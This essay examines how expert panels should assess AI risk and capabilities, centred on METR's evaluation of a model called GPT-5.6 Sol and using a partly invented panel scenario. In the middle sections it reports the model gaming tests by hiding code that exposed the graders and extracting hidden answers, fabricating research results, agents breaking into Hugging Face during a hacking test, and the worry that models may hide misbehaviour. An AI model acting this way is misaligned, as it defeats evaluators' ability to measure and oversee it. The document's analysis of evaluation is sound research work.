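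Questions with a yes-or-no answer are easier to score. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and a lower score is better. If the answer is yes, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04, 60% scores 0.16 and 30% scores 0.49. Over many such questions, the institute could find out whose judgement to trust, which would be impossible if the panel had only signed one vague sentence.

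### What three rounds did to disagreement

The MIT-led study ran for three rounds and asked experts to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad each risk might be by 2030. This is harder than forecasting benchmark scores. Experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They rated "dangerous capabilities", such as deception or skill at designing weapons, highest at 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to about 12%, but the average estimate for every risk was still at least 5%.

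Before the first round, the team needed a rule for when experts had reached consensus on who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it. In the main paper, at least 90% of ratings must be within one point of the median and more than 60% must be exactly on it. In the supplement, the second figure is 50%. The difference may be a mistake, but some results could count as consensus under one version and not the other.

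The experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median rating of "moderately vulnerable". They disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, which a government would most want to know. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

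The main paper doesn't report how much the feedback narrowed the spread of answers, and two features of the design would make such a figure hard to interpret. The later questionnaires were pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, so anyone in a hurry could leave them unchanged. Some of the feedback also came with an AI-generated summary of the comments, which may have made some arguments more prominent than others. The team has published its data, so another researcher could compare the first and last rounds and check whether the experts who changed their answers gave new reasons.

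The average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinions, so readers can easily underestimate how much the experts still disagreed. Its width implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of experts gives the standard deviation of their answers, which is about 14 points if 34 people rated the risk and 31 if 163 did. Some experts must therefore have given figures far from 21.5%.

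Adding up the risks can also mislead. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the same conditions could cause several of them, and if they always occurred together, the chance would be 10%. The researchers didn't ask about the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

"Catastrophic" could also mean different things: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so $100 billion is equivalent to at most 10,000 deaths, far below the million-death threshold. An expert who thought mainly of financial losses could therefore have given a much higher probability than one who thought of deaths, even if they agreed about what AI was likely to do. The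 team acknowledges that its thresholds might not be equivalent. Asking about deaths and financial losses separately would have produced more useful numbers, though the headlines would have been less striking.

### Are the panels alarmist?

People who think these panels exaggerate AI's risks can point to who takes part, since someone who believes AI is mostly harmless is less likely to spend years studying its risks or to volunteer for a survey about them. Saeri and colleagues admit this, and they cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. Their own experts included some doubters, one of whom didn't think AI tools could create their own goals yet.

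The researchers reply that their results are broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That isn't very reassuring, because 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude of each other and would justify quite different policies.

Funding is a weaker reason for suspicion. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risks, helped fund LEAP, yet most of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of AI companies' warnings. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees were among the expert co-authors. The experts rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors, but two people in 272 can't have had much effect on that rating.

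LEAP's record on mathematics suggests that experts have underestimated how fast AI improves, but it doesn't show that they underestimate harm. Harm also depends on whether anyone misuses the technology, how well defences work and how quickly governments respond. We learn little about those from a model's mathematics score, so someone could accept that LEAP's panel underestimated progress in mathematics and still think the Delphi figures are much too high.

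### Or too cautious?

Reporters at the UN launch made the opposite complaint. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Another, from the news agency AFP, said the IPCC had spent years describing climate science without getting governments to act, and asked whether the AI panel would repeat the mistake.

Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". If the panel recommended policies, he said, its work would become politicised and governments would trust its evidence less. Governments could discuss what to do at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate UN forum. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The Safety Report also avoids specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian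 Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

This is Kantrowitz's division between facts and values, and the UN panel found it as hard to maintain as NIH had. The panel wrote in its summary that realising AI's benefits safely "requires dedicated investments and policies" to encourage fair access and protect vulnerable people. At the briefing, Ressa said the most urgent change in governance was to move from moderating individual posts to regulating the systems that spread them. Both are recommendations, whatever the panel calls them, and they rest on judgements about fairness and free speech that the panel didn't set out separately.

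Bengio has a stronger case when he says that governments should choose policies that work in several possible futures. He told reporters that AI progress might stop soon or speed up as AI takes over more of the research, and that societies weren't prepared for the faster path. A panel can say this without choosing a policy, but it would help governments more by giving each path a probability, as LEAP's experts did.

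The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report came out, and the United Nations expected more than 30 of the panel's members to attend. That gave governments with few AI specialists little time to check a technical report. The co-chairs had met member states in New York on 19 June, and Bengio recalled that delegates had asked many questions about the concentration of power and about countries' dependence on AI that they don't control. Many of these governments worried most about being left behind by the technology, so a panel that spoke only about catastrophe would not have addressed their main concern.

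The panel's next annual report is due before the second dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027. By then, the figures in the first report, which run only to May 2026, will be a year old. The panel plans shorter briefs on urgent topics between reports, and it could use them to list any July findings that new evidence has overturned.

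## How to run a panel on AI capabilities, and what would test it

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It got 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and it considered none of these figures robust (METR, 2026). Suppose a government department has to decide whether the model needs extra safeguards, and in early July it asks a consensus panel for a better estimate within six weeks.

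### Why there were three answers

METR reports a "50% time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It isn't the time a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

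*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions that revealed the tests METR would run on them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

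In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so the success rate is 30% and the horizon is below 20 hours. Counting cheating as success gives 70% and a horizon above 20 hours. Discarding the four attempts leaves three successes out of six, or 50%. If the model had been unable to cheat, it would have solved between three and seven of the ten tasks. Discarding is accurate only if it would have done as well on those four tasks as on the other six, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

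In the real evaluation, discarding left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The 95% confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of 40-hour weeks.

METR would have struggled to put an upper limit on even an honest model's ability, because that requires some tasks that are too hard for the model. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66. Adding only a few longer tasks would not help much, because a model that solves three out of five could have a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

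### Turning one number into four questions

If the department asks only how long a task the model can complete, the panel can answer "about a day" and leave everyone to guess what that means. Four narrower questions would be more useful:

1. If testers closed the loopholes that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, what would its 50% time horizon be?
2. What would the horizon be if the model had to succeed 80% of the time?
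3. How often does it complete real research tasks of two to four hours without help?
4. Could it carry out AI research without people?

The first question is about what the model can do, but METR's three figures also depend on how often it cheats. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate of cheating. The panel should report that rate separately, because a company that wants to use the model will care about it.

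The second question addresses an objection that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He points out that succeeding half the time is a low bar and gives no information about reliability. If *b* is 1 in the formula above, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 2.8 hours, and 95% only on tasks of up to 36 minutes. That value of *b* is invented, but the panel could estimate the real one from METR's data.

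The third question is there because METR's tasks are tidier than most work. The fourth matters most to the department, because a model that could improve AI by itself might quickly make the other answers out of date. The list leaves out whether the model needs extra safeguards, because that depends on how much risk the department will accept. The panel should leave that decision to the department.

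### Choosing members and hearing the evidence

The department's statisticians choose twelve members. None of them works for an AI company, takes its money or holds its shares, and this rule covers OpenAI's competitors, who might gain from a harsh verdict. METR's staff and its published critics will speak to the panel instead of sitting on it. The members are:

- four statisticians or specialists in educational testing, who routinely estimate ability from a limited set of questions
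- four programmers who use AI tools at work
- two computer security researchers, who can tell an exploit from a clever solution
- two academics who design AI evaluations.

None of these people has trained a leading AI model. That would be a serious weakness if the panel had to predict the next model, but most of the dispute here is about scoring.

Before the hearing, METR gives the panel a table of every attempt, with the human time for the task and the reason for each score. A separate team relabels a random sample of the attempts without seeing METR's verdicts, then recalculates the horizon using rules it published in advance. The panel releases the results a week before the hearing but withholds the tasks, because companies could train models on them.

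OpenAI speaks first. The panel asks about cheating. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company's own documentation acknowledges cheating and "fabricating research results". The panel also asks for records of real work, some of which OpenAI published in November in *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October, the agents therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of only two to four hours. These figures cover whatever models OpenAI's researchers were using, not GPT-5.6 Sol in particular.

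METR then explains its tasks and scoring, and the critics reply. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He also lists ways the tasks differ from real work, most of which METR had acknowledged. A computer can score every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in few tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that real tasks are much messier and that the gap between them and METR's chart is growing.

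All these critics think METR's figures overstate the model's abilities, so the panel also needs a speaker who thinks 11.3 hours is too low. That view is defensible because METR's standard rule gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved without cheating.

### The finding

In executive session each member first writes down a range and a median for the horizon. They share what they noticed in the evidence, but not their conclusions, and then estimate again. In this invented case two members refuse to give any figure. The others' medians start between 9 and 60 hours and end between 12 and 35. The panel publishes both sets, along with a statement of about 100 words:

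> This finding on GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 14 August 2026 and expires on 14 November 2026. We estimate that the model would complete half of software tasks that take a person 18 hours if testers closed the loopholes it exploited. We put a 70% chance on a figure between 8 and 40 hours, 10% on a lower figure and 20% on a higher one. We put a 3% chance on the model being able to do AI research without people. Ten of our twelve members agree, and the other two think METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support any estimate. We have little reliable evidence about very long tasks.

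The range relies on METR's standard figure of 11.3 hours, which had an interval of 5 to 40. METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure in that figure, so the model's horizon without cheating is probably somewhat longer. The panel gives a 20% chance that the horizon exceeds 40 hours because METR's tasks may have been too short to reveal such an ability. The 3% follows METR's judgement that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based that judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, not on its three figures.

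The panel answers the second and third questions in an annex, which includes a page written by the dissenters. In the annex, the panel also names the result that will show whether it was right, the first retest with the loopholes closed and at least 30 tasks longer than 16 hours. If a model solves 18 of 30 such tasks, its true success rate is probably between 41% and 77%, a much narrower range than five tasks would give.

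A retest of this kind is feasible. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, which suggests the dissenters have a point about real work.

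### Speed

NIH took 12 to 15 months to plan a conference. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in 12 months and about 13-fold in 15, so a panel on NIH's timetable would be discussing models that few people still used. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which raises the range to between 10-fold and 18-fold. Even if the critics are right and the doubling time is eight months, the length would still grow about 3-fold to 4-fold.

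These factors describe task length, not general ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so a model with eight times the horizon is not necessarily eight times as capable.

The best remedy is a standing panel. Before any question comes up, the department could vet about 40 people and agree with companies on what data they will supply. Most of NIH's planning time went to this kind of preparation. The department could then draw twelve of the 40 by lot for each question and have an answer in six weeks, during which task length would grow by about 27%.

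Every finding also needs an expiry date, because officials will read a finding about one model as a finding about AI in general. GPT-5.6 Sol itself does not improve after its release, although programmers build better tools around it. But the expiry date in November is about four and a half months after the department's request in early July, and by then the best models would be handling tasks about twice as long. OpenAI had released a successor, Sol 6.2, by late November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*.

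Some events should prompt a review sooner. The panel could promise to confirm, amend or withdraw its finding within two weeks if a retest falls outside the finding's range, if a new model doubles the best score, or if a serious incident contradicts what the panel wrote.

Members of a standing panel may grow too close to the companies they see every few months, and a minister can dismiss them, as happened to the vaccine committee's members. Drawing members by lot and staggering their terms would help more with the first problem than the second. But a standing panel builds a track record, which NIH's panels never had.

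### Access to the companies' evidence

OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the raw text of the model's reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

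Anthropic gave METR more access later that year. From mid-August to late October, METR's staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at the company. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their report at length.

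Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted material, but it conceded that the public had to depend on its judgement more than was ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown competitors how to go faster.

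His second reason is good if speed is itself the danger. A panel could respect it by sending two members to read everything under a confidentiality agreement. They would tell the other members and the public whether the hidden evidence made the finding more likely, less likely or neither. Readers would still have to trust those two members, but the company would not have chosen them.

The panel should also announce each review before it starts. Suppose a company would allow a reassuring report to appear with probability 0.9 if its model is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous, and would otherwise block publication. Silence is then seven times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe (0.7 against 0.1). Outsiders can treat silence as evidence of danger only if they know a review took place.

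Anthropic has also promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. McCandlish said this commitment was separate from METR's study. Embedded evaluators would be better than an 11-week visit because they could see problems as they arise and testify about them to a panel. To be useful witnesses, they would need a contract that lets them speak without the company's approval, and someone other than the company would have to pay them.

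Companies have more reason to open their records after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. A panel studying GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would have wanted to read METR's report, but it came out on 26 August, twelve days after the imagined finding, so the panel would have had to consider reopening the finding. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as a partnership, which suggests it depended on cooperation. A government could instead require companies to preserve their records after an accident and admit investigators within a week.

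### Independence

METR shows how hard it is to be both well informed and independent. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free access and computing credits from them, and private philanthropies provide most of its money. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* adds that METR shares a building with various AI safety groups. At least one researcher who worked on its 2025 paper on time horizons later moved to Anthropic. A sceptic could suspect METR of going easy on the companies because they can withdraw its access, or of exaggerating the danger because its neighbours and some of its donors may already believe in it.

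Its published work is some evidence against the first suspicion. In May METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public version understated how much research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

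The second suspicion is harder to dismiss, because an alarmist would probably also write a critical review. METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models is weak evidence against that suspicion.

A panel can use people with ties to the companies as witnesses and keep them from voting. If it needs their expertise enough to make them voting members, it should publish each member's estimate beside their interests, so that anyone can recalculate the result without them. For example, three members of a panel of 15 might have company ties and each put the chance of some harm at 5%, while the others say 8, 10, 10, 12, 15, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 30 and 40%. The median is 15% with the three and 17.5% without them, so their votes make little difference. Readers would still have to ask whether the three had persuaded the others to lower their estimates.

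### Questions that nobody can check

Nobody can score a panel's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe until the catastrophe happens or the forecast period ends, and even then one outcome would be weak evidence about whether 2% or 20% was the better estimate. The absence of catastrophes so far is also weak evidence. If 20 leading models have each had the same independent chance *q* of causing one, and none has, then at the 95% confidence level *q* could still be as high as about 14%, the value at which (1 − *q*)²⁰ falls to 0.05. If the next model is more capable than the previous 20, even this limit may not apply to it.

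The evidence about a model's behaviour is ambiguous too. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide it. METR may be right, but a panel that finds both more and less misbehaviour alarming can't learn from either. Before a test, the panel should therefore write down which results would lower its estimate of the risk, such as the model not cheating even when evaluators plant easy opportunities and can read its reasoning.

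A panel can still make credible statements about catastrophic risk that others can check. It can report which dangerous tasks a model has completed in tests, estimate when models will pass particular warning thresholds, and explain what it would advise if they did. For the probability of a catastrophe, it should publish the whole range of its members' estimates and say that no track record shows whose estimates are better. It might write, "Our estimates for 2030 run from 0.5% to 25%. Most of the difference comes from how quickly we expect companies to notice a failure."

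A panel on AI capabilities should avoid trying to agree on a single figure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected outcomes and can play down extreme ones.

### Two published designs

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, wants NeurIPS, the AI field's leading conference, to build scientific consensus for policymakers. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* at Oxford while governments were negotiating the UN panel's structure. The UN then chose a different structure, but the plan is still useful to anyone designing a panel.

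| | NeurIPS proposal | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A standing working group, with papers, debates and surveys at the conference | A committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups of 15 to 20 |
| Company ties | Rules on conflicts of interest | No current ties on the committee. Each working group may have up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. |
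| When it reports | At the annual conference, after work during the year | Every six months, with an annual report and extra reports on urgent topics |
| How it handles disagreement | Discussion and open debate | The experts seek consensus and include all credible positions |
| Power of governments | No formal role | A council of 40 states can add dissenting footnotes, or change the text by a two-thirds vote |

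Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions, such as which evaluations to trust. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a good test case. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in 2024, so its organizers could survey a large part of the field before and after a debate between METR and its critics. Comparing the two surveys would show whether the arguments had persuaded anyone.

One weakness is that the conference isn't independent of the AI industry. Bommasani acknowledges that the industry sends many of the participants, is represented in the conference's leadership and provides much of its funding. He thinks that rules like those for reviewing papers can manage this. But those rules let a reviewer with a conflict pass a paper to someone else, which is harder when a consensus on whether OpenAI's models are dangerous affects nearly every company attending. Another weakness is that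 the conference meets in December, almost six months after METR's evaluation.

The Oxford design is better on both points. Its working group on capabilities could have issued an urgent report in the summer, as a draft, as soon as the group approved it. The half-yearly reports would be slower, with task length growing almost threefold between them.

Letting governments change the text is a mistake. If 27 of the 40 states on the council disliked a finding, they could rewrite it. Morse and colleagues accept this because governments are more likely to use a report they helped shape, and because an annual timetable leaves little time to negotiate every line. Bommasani says scientists at the IPCC can veto changes that don't reflect the science. Governments could instead disagree publicly in footnotes, so readers would still know who wrote the finding.

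### Scoring the findings

A standing panel that publishes probabilities can build up a record by averaging its Brier scores. For *n* findings with stated probabilities *p* and outcomes *o* (1 if true, 0 if false), the average, or mean squared error, is

(1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)².

Suppose the panel gives ten findings a probability of 70% each, and seven turn out to be true. Its score is

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21.

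Somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the panel has done slightly better.

A panel gets its best expected score by publishing the probability it believes. If it believes that a finding has probability *p* but publishes *q*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so a panel that overstates its confidence should expect a worse score.

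Ten findings are too few to prove a panel's skill. If each finding were a coin toss, seven or more of the ten would come true 17% of the time, while 21 or more out of 30 would come true only 2% of the time. Even with 30, the findings have to be fairly independent. If ten of them concern the same model and depend on the same METR tasks, one mistake could make all ten wrong.

Beating someone who always says 50% is also too easy. If 70% of such findings come true anyway, a person who knows only that and always says 70% will score 0.21 as well. A skilled panel has to tell the likely findings from the doubtful ones. Suppose it had given five of the ten a probability of 90%, and all five came true, while it gave the other five 50%, and two came true. Its score would be

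(5 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.5² + 2 × 0.5²)/10 = 0.13.

For AI capabilities, a better baseline is a simple rule that the recent trend will continue, or the median forecast from LEAP, the monthly survey of AI experts. If the panel can't forecast more accurately than either of them, the department could save money by not running it.

An outside body should score every published probability, including those in findings that have expired. The panel must not choose which findings to score, because it could improve its record by picking easy ones. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, the 70% range would add 0.09 to the total if the retest result fell between 8 and 40 hours, and 0.49 if it did not. If nobody ran the retest, the outside body should record that too, because a panel whose findings are seldom tested has not earned a good record.

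### Parallel panels

It can take years to get enough outcomes to check a panel's judgments against, but the department can test within weeks whether separate panels agree when they hear the same evidence. It could draw three panels of twelve by lot from its pool of 40, have them all attend the same hearing, and keep them apart until each had published. Experiments with medical panels found that those given the same evidence could reach noticeably different verdicts.

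Suppose the three panels estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 15, 18 and 22 hours. The department could then stop worrying about who sat on which panel. If the estimates were 9, 20 and 60 hours, a range of 8 to 40 hours from any one panel would look too narrow, and the department should plan for the wider spread.

The three panels could agree and still be wrong, because all of them would have relied on METR's tasks. If those tasks are too easy compared with real work, all three estimates could be too high. Comparing parallel panels shows how much of a verdict is due to chance, but its accuracy has to be checked against later outcomes.

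The department could also vary one feature of the panel at a time over several questions. It might let one panel read the redacted evidence and see whether its Brier score improved. It might give another panel three members from AI companies and see whether its estimates moved in the companies' favour. People now argue about both points mostly from principle.

Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus. This is a danger when rival organisations publish at different times and answer different questions, because each side can cite the verdict it prefers. The department can reduce the danger by publishing all three findings together, along with an estimate that combines them using a rule it set in advance. If the panels still disagree, their findings will show a disagreement that already existed and that a single panel would have hidden.
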